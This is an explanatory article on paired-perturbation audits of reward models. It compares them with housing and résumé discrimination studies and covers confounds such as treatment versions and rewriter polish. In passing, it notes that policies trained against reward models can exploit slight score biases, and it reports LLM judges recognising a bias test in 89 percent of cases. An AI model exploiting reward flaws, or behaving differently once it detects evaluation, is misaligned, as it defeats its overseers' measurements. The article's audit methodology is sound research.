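# Paired-perturbation audits of reward models and their hidden confounds

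## Background: reward models, paired tests and audit studies

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose between outputs. A paired-perturbation audit tests which properties of a response raise its score. The auditor takes a response, produces a second version meant to differ from it in one property, such as length, flattery or formatting, and compares the two scores. If longer versions consistently score higher despite adding nothing useful, the reward model is rewarding length itself.

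The *target feature* is the property that the auditor means to change. Someone who lengthens an answer will usually also add an example, soften a claim or repair a clumsy sentence, and each of these *off-target changes* can affect the score too. Social scientists face the same problem in *audit studies*. Since the 1970s, they have sent matched testers to landlords and matched résumés to employers to detect discrimination, and critics have questioned whether the pairs really matched.

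### How a reward model learns from choices

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers usually convert them by adding a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text into one number. For the training data, annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Sometimes they also record how strongly they prefer it, but most developers keep only the choice.

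To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent.

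Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose the model scores the chosen response at 1 and the rejected one at 2. It then gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 27 percent, so the loss is high (about 1.31), and the next update to the network raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

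Annotators are not asked to explain their choices. If people tend to pick the longer of two answers because it covers more of the topic, training can reduce the loss by rewarding coverage, length, or a mixture of the two, and the choices alone may not be enough to distinguish these possibilities.

Under this formula, adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference, and so the probability, unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant may vary from prompt to prompt, so ordinary training leaves the general level of the scores on each prompt undetermined. This matters for any audit because only score differences within a prompt are meaningful. If an answer about tax law scores 3.1 and a poem scores 1.4, those scores don't show which is better. This limit comes more from how developers collect data than from the mathematics. Developers usually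 compare responses to the same prompt, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that theory doesn't require this and argues that comparisons across prompts could improve the annotations.

### What the scores are used for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the *policy*, generates responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats over many batches, giving the policy many chances to exploit even a slight bias in the scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since the reward at best approximates what people want.

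Reward models are also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates several answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, so a bias in the reward model directly affects which answer the user sees. Researchers also use the scores to compare the outputs of different language models.

RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. For problems with checkable answers, such as much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. According to Lambert, preference training is left largely with style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. These include length, flattery and formatting, so biases toward them most affect the part of training that still depends on reward models.

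An *LLM judge* is closely related to a reward model. It is a general language model that a developer asks, in ordinary words, to rate a response or choose between two. Judges became popular because human preference data are expensive. A widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain itself briefly and then give a verdict. It also instructs the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence the decision. Its designers evidently expected all of these to matter, and an audit can test whether the instruction works.

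### Why average scores do not isolate length

An auditor who wants to know whether a reward model favours long responses might simply take a dataset, sort the responses into long and short, and compare the average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method and write it as

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i)$$

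where $w_i$ is 1 if response $i$ has the feature (here, if it is long) and 0 if it does not, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the responses of each kind. The formula measures how length and score go together in that dataset. It does not measure what length does to the score.

A made-up example shows the gap between the two. Imagine a reward model that pays no attention to length. It gives every clean response 5 points and every sloppy one, full of typos and broken formatting, 3 points. In the auditor's dataset the people who wrote short answers were mostly in a hurry, so the short answers are also the sloppy ones:

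| | Clean (5 points) | Sloppy (3 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 9 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Short responses | 4 | 6 | 3.8 |

The naive comparison gives an estimated length effect of one full point, when the true effect is zero. Collecting more data will not help, because ten thousand responses in the same proportions would give the same estimate with a narrower margin of error. The comparison can also hide a real bias. If the reward model really does add one point for length, but six in ten long answers are sloppy compared with one in ten short ones, both groups average 4.8.

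In this example, the auditor could fix the problem by comparing clean responses only with clean ones and sloppy responses only with sloppy ones. That works because sloppiness is labeled. Real responses also differ in accuracy, tone, vocabulary and much else that no dataset records. They answer different prompts, too, and the scores for each prompt include an undetermined constant. If difficult questions draw longer answers, the naive difference mixes any effect of length with the general level of scores on difficult questions. Subtracting the scores of two versions of one response to the same prompt cancels that constant.

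The problem also occurs in practice. When Reber and colleagues examined several reward models that rank high on a standard benchmark, the naive method gave much larger effects of length than their paired method did.

### Testers at the landlord's door

Labour economists came to paired tests in a similar way. As Neumark (2012) recounts in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, earlier researchers took survey data on wages or employment, adjusted for schooling, experience and other proxies for productivity, and called the remaining gap between groups discrimination. But employers see things about workers that surveys do not record, so researchers began creating applicants who were alike except for their group.

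In housing, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did this on a national scale in the spring of 1977. Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) report in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* that about 300 white and 300 black testers carried out 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas. Supervisors paired white and black testers of the same sex and matched them as closely as they could on age, general appearance, income and family size. The two testers visited the same agency one after the other, asked for the same kind of housing, and filled in standard forms without comparing notes. The department drew the agencies at random from newspaper advertisements. A study that uses live testers in this way is called an *in-person audit*.

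Audits of reward models repeat this study's arithmetic. Agents gave the white tester the better answer about whether an apartment was available in 30 percent of the rental audits and the black tester the better answer in 11 percent; in the rest there was no difference. Some of those unequal answers must be accidents, since an apartment can be rented to someone else between two visits. Accidents should favor each tester equally often, so the researchers subtracted one share from the other and reported a net difference of 19 percentage points. On a broader index of availability, they put discrimination at 27 percent in the rental market and 15 percent in sales. At the rental rate, a black apartment hunter who visited four agents would have a 72 percent chance of encountering discrimination at least once.

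Paired tests of racial discrimination rest on the presumption that a systematic difference in treatment must be due to race, because the testers were alike in everything else that mattered. HUD's *Housing Discrimination Study 2000* used 4,600 paired tests in 23 metropolitan areas, and its *Housing Discrimination Against Racial And Ethnic Minorities 2012*, the fourth study in the series, covered 28. HUD's testing programme had been running for nearly four decades by 2015, when Turner and James introduced a collection of papers on it in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*.

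### Résumés in place of people

Live testers are expensive, which keeps the number of pairs small, so one badly matched pair can change the result. Testers also know what the study is for, and one who expects discrimination may behave in a way that helps to produce it. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman also doubted that coaching could ever make two people alike in an employer's eyes. Researchers responded by replacing the testers with written applications and counting the replies, a design called a *correspondence study*.

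The most famous one is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent most employers four fictitious résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively African-American name. They then waited for employers to call or e-mail with interview invitations.

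Employers called back 9.65 percent of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45 percent of the same number with African-American names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points means that a white applicant needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback and a black applicant about fifteen. By the study's estimate, a white name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience. Better credentials also helped white applicants more, raising the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for résumés with white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for those with African-American names.

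The design assigns names to résumés at random rather than sending an employer the same résumé under two names, which would reveal the experiment. Across thousands of applications, random assignment spreads strong and weak résumés evenly over the two sets of names, so the résumés themselves cannot explain the gap in callbacks. It does not establish that a name conveys only race. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledge that their outcome measure is crude. A callback is neither a job nor a wage, and 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callbacks.

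### From employers to reward models

The résumé study maps onto the audit of a reward model almost line by line:

| Correspondence study | Audit of a reward model |
|---|---|
| Employer | Reward model |
| Job advertisement | Prompt |
| Application | Response |
| Name on the application | Target feature, such as length |
| Callback | Score |
| Gap in callback rates | Average score difference between versions |
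| Anything besides race that the name conveys | Off-target change |

Auditing a reward model is in several respects easier than running a résumé study with employers. An employer who receives the same résumé every week will notice, whereas a model that keeps no memory between requests will not. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Prestige over merit*, a study of simulated peer review. They submitted ten scientific papers to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini under 40 invented author names and four universities, 50 times for each combination and with five different requests, and collected 402,500 responses in all. Because the manuscript stays the same while the author changes, its quality cannot account for a difference in treatment. In every field, papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores. A reward model can be tested repeatedly in the same way, and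 an auditor can give it both versions of a response under the same prompt, whereas a résumé study cannot risk sending an employer both versions of the same résumé.

A reward model's score carries more information than a callback. On the usual account, an employer calls back applicants who clear a threshold, and the researcher never learns by how much they cleared or missed it. Most of the advertisements in the Boston and Chicago study therefore yielded no information about race. A reward model gives each version a number, so every pair contributes information, even when both responses are excellent or both are hopeless. This weakens another of Heckman and Siegelman's objections, which concerns groups that have the same average but differ in how widely they vary around it. The objection applies again wherever auditors turn scores back into wins and losses.

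Showing a model both versions at once can reveal that it is being tested. A standard reward model avoids this because it scores each response separately, but an LLM judge that compares two responses sees them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current language models to rank four candidates whose applications were identical except for the name. The instructions permitted ties, and the models tied the candidates every time, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what such a request had been for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. An auditor cannot estimate bias from a test that is this easy to recognise. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing candidates of different quality, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11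 positions, an effect comparable to or larger than any they found for race.

### Résumé audits of language models

That study is one of a growing number that send fictitious applications to language models instead of employers. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) altered real applications for teaching posts in a large American school district and asked a range of models to rate the candidates. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. An earlier version of the work, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, reports that the researchers also asked the models for each candidate's race and gender to check that the edit had registered, a precaution worth copying. In most cases the answers agreed with the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time.

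In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 résumé pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with black names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of black names, the largest being 3.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran, using newer models and several ways of asking the question, found no demographic difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

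The researchers also nearly reported an effect that did not exist. When they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, the change appeared to shift ratings against black names by 0.32 points. But in that subset the black and white names were attached to different applications, so the researchers were making the naive comparison that the experiment was designed to rule out. Once they accounted for the difference in applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

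These audits test decisions about people, and a name is convenient to change because the researcher can swap it without altering any other word of the application. Making an answer longer requires adding words, which will also inform, repeat, hedge or reassure. Flattery and formatting are a little easier to add, but they too can alter how clear or confident a response seems. So although reward model audits deal entirely in text, their pairs are more like the two testers in an in-person housing audit than two copies of a résumé. Researchers make the two responses as alike as possible, but the reward model may still respond to the remaining differences. The strength of this analogy depends on how much a given edit changes. Where it holds, the old objections to in-person audits also apply to reward models, and collecting more scores does not answer them.

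## Deciding what it means to change one feature

In an audit of a reward model, the auditor usually has to produce one response in each pair, and many different texts would satisfy a request such as "make this answer longer". Before creating any pairs, the auditor has to decide which responses the effect should describe and what kind of edit counts as changing the feature.

### The effect, and on which responses

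As in the naive comparison, let $W$ be 1 for responses with the target feature and 0 for the rest. Write $Y(1)$ for the version of a response with the feature and $Y(0)$ for the version without it, the two being identical in every other respect. The dataset contains only one of them. Statisticians call the two scores *potential outcomes*, and Reber and colleagues use them to define the average treatment effect (ATE) of a feature:

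$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))\big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a stated set of prompts $X$ and their responses. Restricting it to the responses that already have the feature gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and restricting it to those that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU):

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

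An auditor estimates the ATT by removing the feature from responses that have it, and estimates the ATU by adding it to responses that don't. Both are the score with the feature minus the score without it, so a positive number means that the feature raises the score. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of responses with and without the feature.

These numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a reward model adds one point for length when the question is hard and nothing when it is easy. In the dataset, 80 percent of the long responses and 20 percent of the short ones answer hard questions. Shortening the long responses then lowers their score by 0.8 points on average, while lengthening the short ones raises theirs by 0.2. If 30 percent of the responses are long, the ATE is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. An auditor who collected more long responses would report a larger ATE for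 the same reward model.

Which effect to report depends on what the audit is for. A developer who worries that training will make a concise policy wordy needs the effect of lengthening short responses. Someone who wants to know how much length contributes to the scores of current long responses needs the effect of shortening those responses.

Reber and colleagues found substantial differences between these effects in their tests, and suggest that reward models may be asymmetric because human preferences often are. That cannot be the whole explanation for a reward model that scores each response separately. Its scores do not depend on which version came first, so exactly reversing an edit must change the score by the same amount in the other direction. Any asymmetry must come from starting with different responses or from edits that do not reverse each other.

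The feature makes no sense for some responses. When Reber and colleagues had a language model change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They therefore use only datasets in which the feature is consistently well defined.

### One instruction, several edits

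They instructed the rewriter to make an answer longer or shorter but "change *nothing* else", which no rewriter can do literally. Given a scrappy list of the advantages of "ssd's", the rewriter corrected the abbreviation, spelled it out and explained the first item in a full sentence. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.134 and the rewrite 0.174, but the two differed in spelling, clarity and explanation as well as length.

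Epidemiologists call this problem *multiple versions of treatment*. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, take the example of surgery at a hospital with three surgeons. A patient may fare differently under each, so "the outcome under surgery" is not a single number. They write the outcome as $Y(a,k)$, where $a$ is the treatment and $k$ the version. If each patient would have the same outcome under every version, a condition called *treatment variation irrelevance*, the distinction doesn't matter. Otherwise, the effect of surgery depends on who operates.

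A short answer to the question of how to hard-boil an egg shows how badly the condition can fail for length. The original answer has 12 words, and each of the three longer versions below has exactly 30. The scores are invented.

| Version | Response | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | 2.0 | |
| Padding | To hard-boil the egg, boil the egg for ten minutes. After the ten minutes of boiling have passed, you should then go ahead and cool the egg in cold water. | 1.6 | −0.4 |
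| Elaboration | Bring a pan of water to the boil and lower the egg in gently. After ten minutes, lift the egg out and cool it in a bowl of cold water. | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| New facts | Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. Older eggs peel more easily than fresh ones, and boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge. | 2.9 | +0.9 |

Suppose these changes are typical of the whole dataset. If a rewriter pads eight answers in ten, elaborates one and adds facts to one, the measured effect of length on the score will be −0.18 points. If another rewriter pads one in ten, elaborates five and adds facts to four, the measured effect will be +0.57 points, even though the reward model and the number of words added to each answer are the same.

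Versions can also create a false asymmetry between adding and removing a feature. People who wrote long answers may have had more facts to convey, so a rewriter that shortens their answers deletes facts. When the same rewriter lengthens a short answer and has no facts to add, it pads. The auditor would then find an effect of, say, +0.9 on long responses and −0.4 on short ones, and might conclude that the reward model treats the two groups differently. In *Versions of Treatment*, a set of lecture slides on this debate, Lundberg (2019) warns that apparent differences in how units respond to a treatment may really be differences in the treatment they received.

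### Three remedies

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every edit to a text is a compound treatment, because it combines the variable of interest with the particular words that express it. They take three remedies from VanderWeele and Hernan's work: specifying the edit more tightly, varying the version and checking that the effect is stable, or estimating an average effect over versions.

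The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán gave the classic illustration of tighter specification when he asked whether water kills. In Lundberg's account, the question concerns the London cholera outbreak of 1854 and becomes answerable only as "water" is specified in stages. It ends up meaning a swig of water from the Broad Street pump between August 31 and September 10, without rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts, compared with drinking only from other pumps. An auditor can tighten "longer" in the same way, to "add about 18 words that restate what the answer already says, make no new claim, and leave existing errors alone". The result is clear but narrow, and it doesn't show how the reward model scores elaboration.

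Some theorists of causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, reject the idea that hidden versions are a separate problem. Lundberg presents their view that a correct graph already implies a well-defined effect, so any remaining vagueness means the graph is wrong. In practice, an auditor who took this view would have to do much the same work, drawing length, repetition and information as separate variables and saying which one the edit changes.

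To vary the version, an auditor writes several kinds of lengthening and scores them all. Résumé-style audits do this by using more than one name per group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that with a single name an auditor cannot tell the quirks of that name from an effect of the group. The strength of the change is worth varying too. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote résumé prose that hinted at applicants' ethnic and cultural backgrounds with three levels of obviousness. All nine language models identified the background every time from the plainest hints, but their success with the faintest ones ranged from 9 to 69 percent. An audit of length that only doubles the word count could miss how a reward model treats one extra sentence.

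VanderWeele and Hernan show that researchers can average over versions of a treatment without recording them. If they assign the treatment at random, the ordinary difference in means estimates a real average effect. That effect compares what would happen if everyone received the treatment, in whatever version they would have got, with what would happen if everyone went without. A patient who cannot choose a surgeon wants to know this average. But it holds only for the current way of assigning versions, so it can change if the surgeons do.

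An audit of length averages over whatever mix of padding, elaboration and new facts the rewriter adds. For a reward model, the mix that matters is often the one the policy would produce if training pushed it to write more, and there is no reason to expect the two to match. Auditors can at least label a sample of their edits by type and report the shares. Yang and colleagues apply a version of this remedy, using paraphrases to estimate how much of an effect comes from rewording alone.

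### Length with the content held fixed

Some changes in an edited answer are part of changing the feature, while others only accompany it. A useful test is whether a competent writer could change the feature without making the other change. Lengthening an answer means adding words by definition, but it doesn't require correcting the spelling, since a writer could have lengthened the answer about solid-state drives and left the mistakes in.

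By that test, information is separable from length, because the padded egg answer is longer and tells the reader nothing new. Whether an auditor *should* separate them depends on the question. The *total effect* of lengthening includes whatever the extra words convey. The *content-fixed effect* compares a long and a short response that convey the same things. With $C(1)$ for the content that comes with the longer version, $C(0)$ for the content of the shorter one and $c$ for a content shared by both, the two are

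$$\text{Total} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{long},C(1)) - r(\text{short},C(0))\big], \qquad \text{Content-fixed} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{long},c) - r(\text{short},c)\big]$$

A developer predicting what training will do to the policy needs the total effect, because the policy can add content. Someone who accuses a reward model of length bias needs the effect with content held fixed. A large positive total effect may not be a fault if people prefer the extra information.

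Adding facts to the egg answer raised its score by 0.9, and padding lowered it by 0.4. The difference of 1.3 points measures the effect of the facts themselves only if 18 informative words carry the same penalty as 18 repetitive ones. They probably don't, because the padding is also clumsy. Extra words either add content or repeat it, so a test of length that keeps content fixed always tests repetition too.

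### What a name carries

Researchers who audit employers for discrimination have argued about the same difficulty for two decades. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, and later the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, pointed out that distinctively black names can also suggest a poorer or less educated family. Employers who prefer Emily to Lakisha may be responding partly to class.

However, a name can carry a signal that doesn't affect the decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models on Chilean surnames. Elite surnames also tend to be rare, so the study included rare surnames with no elite association as a control. When forced to guess, all eight models linked the elite names to prestigious schools and universities more strongly than the control names. When they scored otherwise identical applications, the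 elite names had no consistent advantage, and for five models any difference was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. So an auditor who finds an off-target change in a pair of responses still has to check whether it affects the score.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, turned the worry about names into a general condition. Political scientists often ask people whether they would support attacking a country, and describe it to half of them as a democracy and to the other half as not one. Respondents who read "a democracy" also become more likely to picture a country in Europe. The survey then measures the effect of both beliefs. *Information equivalence* requires that the wording $Z$ leave each respondent's beliefs $B$ about the background unchanged:

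$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

Background here means anything the factor under study does not cause. A country's continent is background, for example, because becoming a democracy does not change it. Randomly assigning the wording does not help satisfy the condition, and Dafoe and colleagues found any awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

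They also tried three ways of addressing it. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details helped with those details and closely related ones but not with others. Describing a scenario in which chance had decided the country's form of government tended to help with all of them, though it raised other problems. Stating details suits response pairs best, because an auditor can list the facts that both versions must contain, though the list does not control tone or organisation.

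For reward models, the condition needs to be split in two. The texts should differ only in the target feature, as Dafoe and colleagues would want. But a reward model may also score a padded answer as though it were more accurate, because longer answers in its training data usually were. An inference like that would confound a survey experiment, but an audit for length bias is partly meant to detect it, so controlling for it would hide the bias.

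### Whether there is anything to switch

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the idea of an otherwise identical applicant misunderstands what race is. In this view, social relations and meanings make up the category, so race is not a separable trait that a person could have had a different version of. If a researcher holds all those relations and meanings constant, no race remains to vary. A 2020 essay in Phenomenal World similarly argues that no amount of experimental care can repair the logic of isolating an effect of race.

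Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, reply by shifting attention from the trait to other people's perception of it, which begins at a definite moment and which an experimenter can change. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, so that researchers can study exposure to a racial cue or compare members of one group who differ in a single element that someone could change. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues that both replies, and Kohler-Hausmann's rejection of the method, are inadequate because they don't account for how researchers actually test for discrimination in studies such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, since research on race often violates the conditions for causal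 inference.

Much of this dispute does not carry over to text. An auditor can edit a response directly, adding 18 words without first settling what length really is. A finished response also has no history that its length has already shaped, whereas race shapes a person's schooling and neighbourhood long before any job application. The difference between the two scores is a fact about the reward model, whatever anyone calls that difference.

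The doubt about "otherwise identical" does carry over, more strongly for some features than for others. Removing the markers for bold type leaves every word in place. Flattery is harder to isolate, because the same praise can be flattery of a weak essay and a fair comment on a good one. Helpfulness is harder still, because it depends on the content of the response. For features like these, the practical approach is Sen and Wasow's, in which the auditor changes one element, such as an opening compliment, and reports the effect of that element. Experiments also cannot determine whether extra coverage is a legitimate reason for a higher score, because that is a judgement about what makes an answer good.

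### Different cues for the same group

If cues merely stood in for a group, an auditor's choice of cue should matter little. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three language models for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled a user's race through a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement or African American dialect. For each cue, they measured how much the answer to each prompt differed from the answer without a cue, then correlated those differences between cues.

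Different lists of black names had nearly the same effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was lower between names and explicit statements, at 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. Answers for black and white users under one cue were far more strongly correlated (0.98) than answers for one group under different cues (0.66). Some of that gap must reflect the compound treatment problem, because the cues also differ in format: a name adds a short note to the prompt, an earlier conversation adds pages, and dialect rewrites the question.

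The choice of cue also affected which race the model appeared to favour. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one pair of cues produced clearly opposite results. An auditor relying on a single cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues about 32 percent of the time.

An edit can change a model's answers without conveying the intended trait, as happened with OLMo-2. When asked to guess users' race, it never identified a dialect speaker as black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its advice than in that of the other two models. The comparison is imperfect because the white users wrote standard English rather than a dialect of their own. Still, something in the wording changed the answers. Reading level is one possible cause, since it predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations.

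Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the result for each, along with the range, instead of pooling the results. For the egg, that means publishing −0.4, +0.5 and +0.9 side by side, because their average, 0.33, doesn't match the result of any of the three edits.

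## Writing the paired responses and checking the edits

After choosing which versions of a feature to test, the auditor needs paired responses. The five usual ways of making them preserve very different amounts of the original text.

| Method | What stays fixed | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a fixed phrase | Every word of the original | Almost nothing | The phrase sounds out of place, or the result holds only for that wording |
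| Reformatting by rule | The words, though not their layout | Some programming | The rule finds nothing to change, or damages code and tables |
| Editing by hand | Whatever the editor takes care to keep | Paid time for every pair | Editors differ in style, and samples stay small |
| Rewriting with a language model | Most of the content, if the model follows instructions | Little money, but time for checking | The model corrects, polishes or adds things unasked |
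| Generating two fresh responses | Only the prompt and the model answering it | Little | Facts, examples and structure all differ |

The first two methods suit small, local features. A program can add a closing pleasantry or strip out bold type, but making an answer more tactful takes a writer. A careful human editor can follow an instruction such as "restate, but add no new claim", and will notice when the instruction makes no sense for a particular answer. Editing hundreds of answers this way is slow, so hand-edited pairs are most useful as a small reference set for judging pairs made by faster methods.

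To generate fresh responses, the auditor has a model answer the same prompt twice, for example once briefly and once thoroughly. Both answers read naturally, but they may cover different facts, so this method differs from the naive comparison only in holding the prompt constant. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, consider a related measure, which samples many answers to each prompt and compares the average scores of those with and without a feature. They find this definition natural but don't use it because answers with a rare feature are hard to sample.

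### Fixed wording that people rarely use

A fixed phrase can distort a result even though it leaves every other word alone. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, trained eleven language models to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They then tested the models on templates such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", filling the blank with words for six racial groups. For each group $g$, they compared the rate at which a model wrongly labelled sentences negative with the average rate for all groups:

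$$\text{gap}_g = \text{FPR}_g - \overline{\text{FPR}}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) here is the share of neutral or positive sentences that the model classified as negative. On one of the three sets of templates, most models made this error significantly more often than average when the sentence mentioned White people. All of them were also less likely than average to misclassify a neutral or negative sentence about White people as positive.

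Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models' apparent bias against White people comes from the templates. American writers tend to mention a person's race only when the person isn't white, a pattern linguists call *markedness*. "Black president" is therefore a familiar phrase and "White president" an odd one, so a template that produces both compares ordinary text with strange text. Four models showed a similar pattern when the researchers asked them for a label without the extra training, so that training was not the cause. But the researchers did not test the markedness explanation directly, and it doesn't explain why many models had similar gaps for African Americans, whose race writers do mention.

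An auditor who puts "What a wonderful question!" in front of every answer runs the same risk. The phrase suits a reply to a curious child but sounds out of place before instructions for treating a burn. If the score falls, the reward model may be penalising either flattery or a misplaced sentence. Kohankhaki and colleagues point to studies that take group membership from people's own descriptions of themselves, which avoids the odd sentences. An auditor can do something equivalent with responses by finding answers that already contain a compliment and deleting it.

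### What language models change unasked

A language model can fit an edit to its context, but it also tends to improve whatever it rewrites. Wang and colleagues explicitly tell their rewriters to leave mistakes, harmful content and possible improvements alone unless the edit requires a change. Such instructions do not always work, as examples from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, show. Their system trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model prefers one response to another. To test an explanation, another model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Their prompt also forbids fixing mistakes. These are the three additions that they present as representative:

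| Behaviour to add | Words before and after | What else changed | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the source before answering | 2 → 6 | "System" became "systems", and a full stop appeared | +1.20 |
| Answer directly before giving context (can cattle fly?) | 53 → 57 | The answer now says clearly that cattle can't fly | +2.73 |
| Ask which type of wave the user means | 22 → 27 | An irrelevant question about the moon disappeared | +2.47 |

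In the wave example, the rewriter replaced the question about the moon with the new one, so the gain of 2.47 points combines the effects of adding a useful question and deleting a useless one. In the matching removal, the rewriter only deleted one sentence inviting the user to be more specific, and the score fell by just 0.31. The two edits started from different responses, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the deleted question, but it shows why the auditor needs to know that the question was deleted.

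Other side effects are harder to see. A rewriter may smooth a clumsy transition, drop a qualification or replace plain words with ones it uses often. It may also add facts to make the requested feature convincing. In an example from He and colleagues, adding a statement of uncertainty to a forecast of 70 percent accuracy introduced "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the original.

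Polishing biases additions and removals in opposite directions. Let $\tau$ be the effect of the target feature and $\delta$ the points that a response gains from being polished. The score difference is always the version with the feature minus the version without it, so

$$\text{adding the feature: } \tau + \delta, \qquad \text{removing the feature: } \tau - \delta$$

If the feature has no effect on the reward but the polish added by rewriting raises it by 0.3 points, the auditor will find a preference of 0.3 for the feature when adding it and 0.3 against it when removing it. Double rewriting tries to cancel this polish effect, $\delta$, by passing both versions through the rewriter. Wang and colleagues' formal definition also calls for two rewrites, one with the feature and one without, but to save money they used the original response as the version without it, which leaves $\delta$ in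 the result.

### Testers who knew what the study was for

Heckman and Siegelman's first criticism of in-person audits was that testers differed in ways that nobody had matched. Neumark expresses the problem in a simple model where an employer's treatment of an applicant depends on expected productivity and possibly on race. For testers with identical credentials, the average gap in treatment is

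$$\gamma + \mathbb{E}[X_B] - \mathbb{E}[X_W]$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of discrimination and $X_B$ and $X_W$ stand for everything else about the black and white testers that affects their expected productivity. The gap equals $\gamma$ only if the other two terms cancel.

Neumark adds that even traits weakly related to productivity can cause a large bias, because the researchers have matched the testers on everything else. When two applicants have the same schooling and experience, an employer has little besides manner and appearance to distinguish them. Likewise, when two responses contain the same facts, a small difference in polish can decide which one scores higher.

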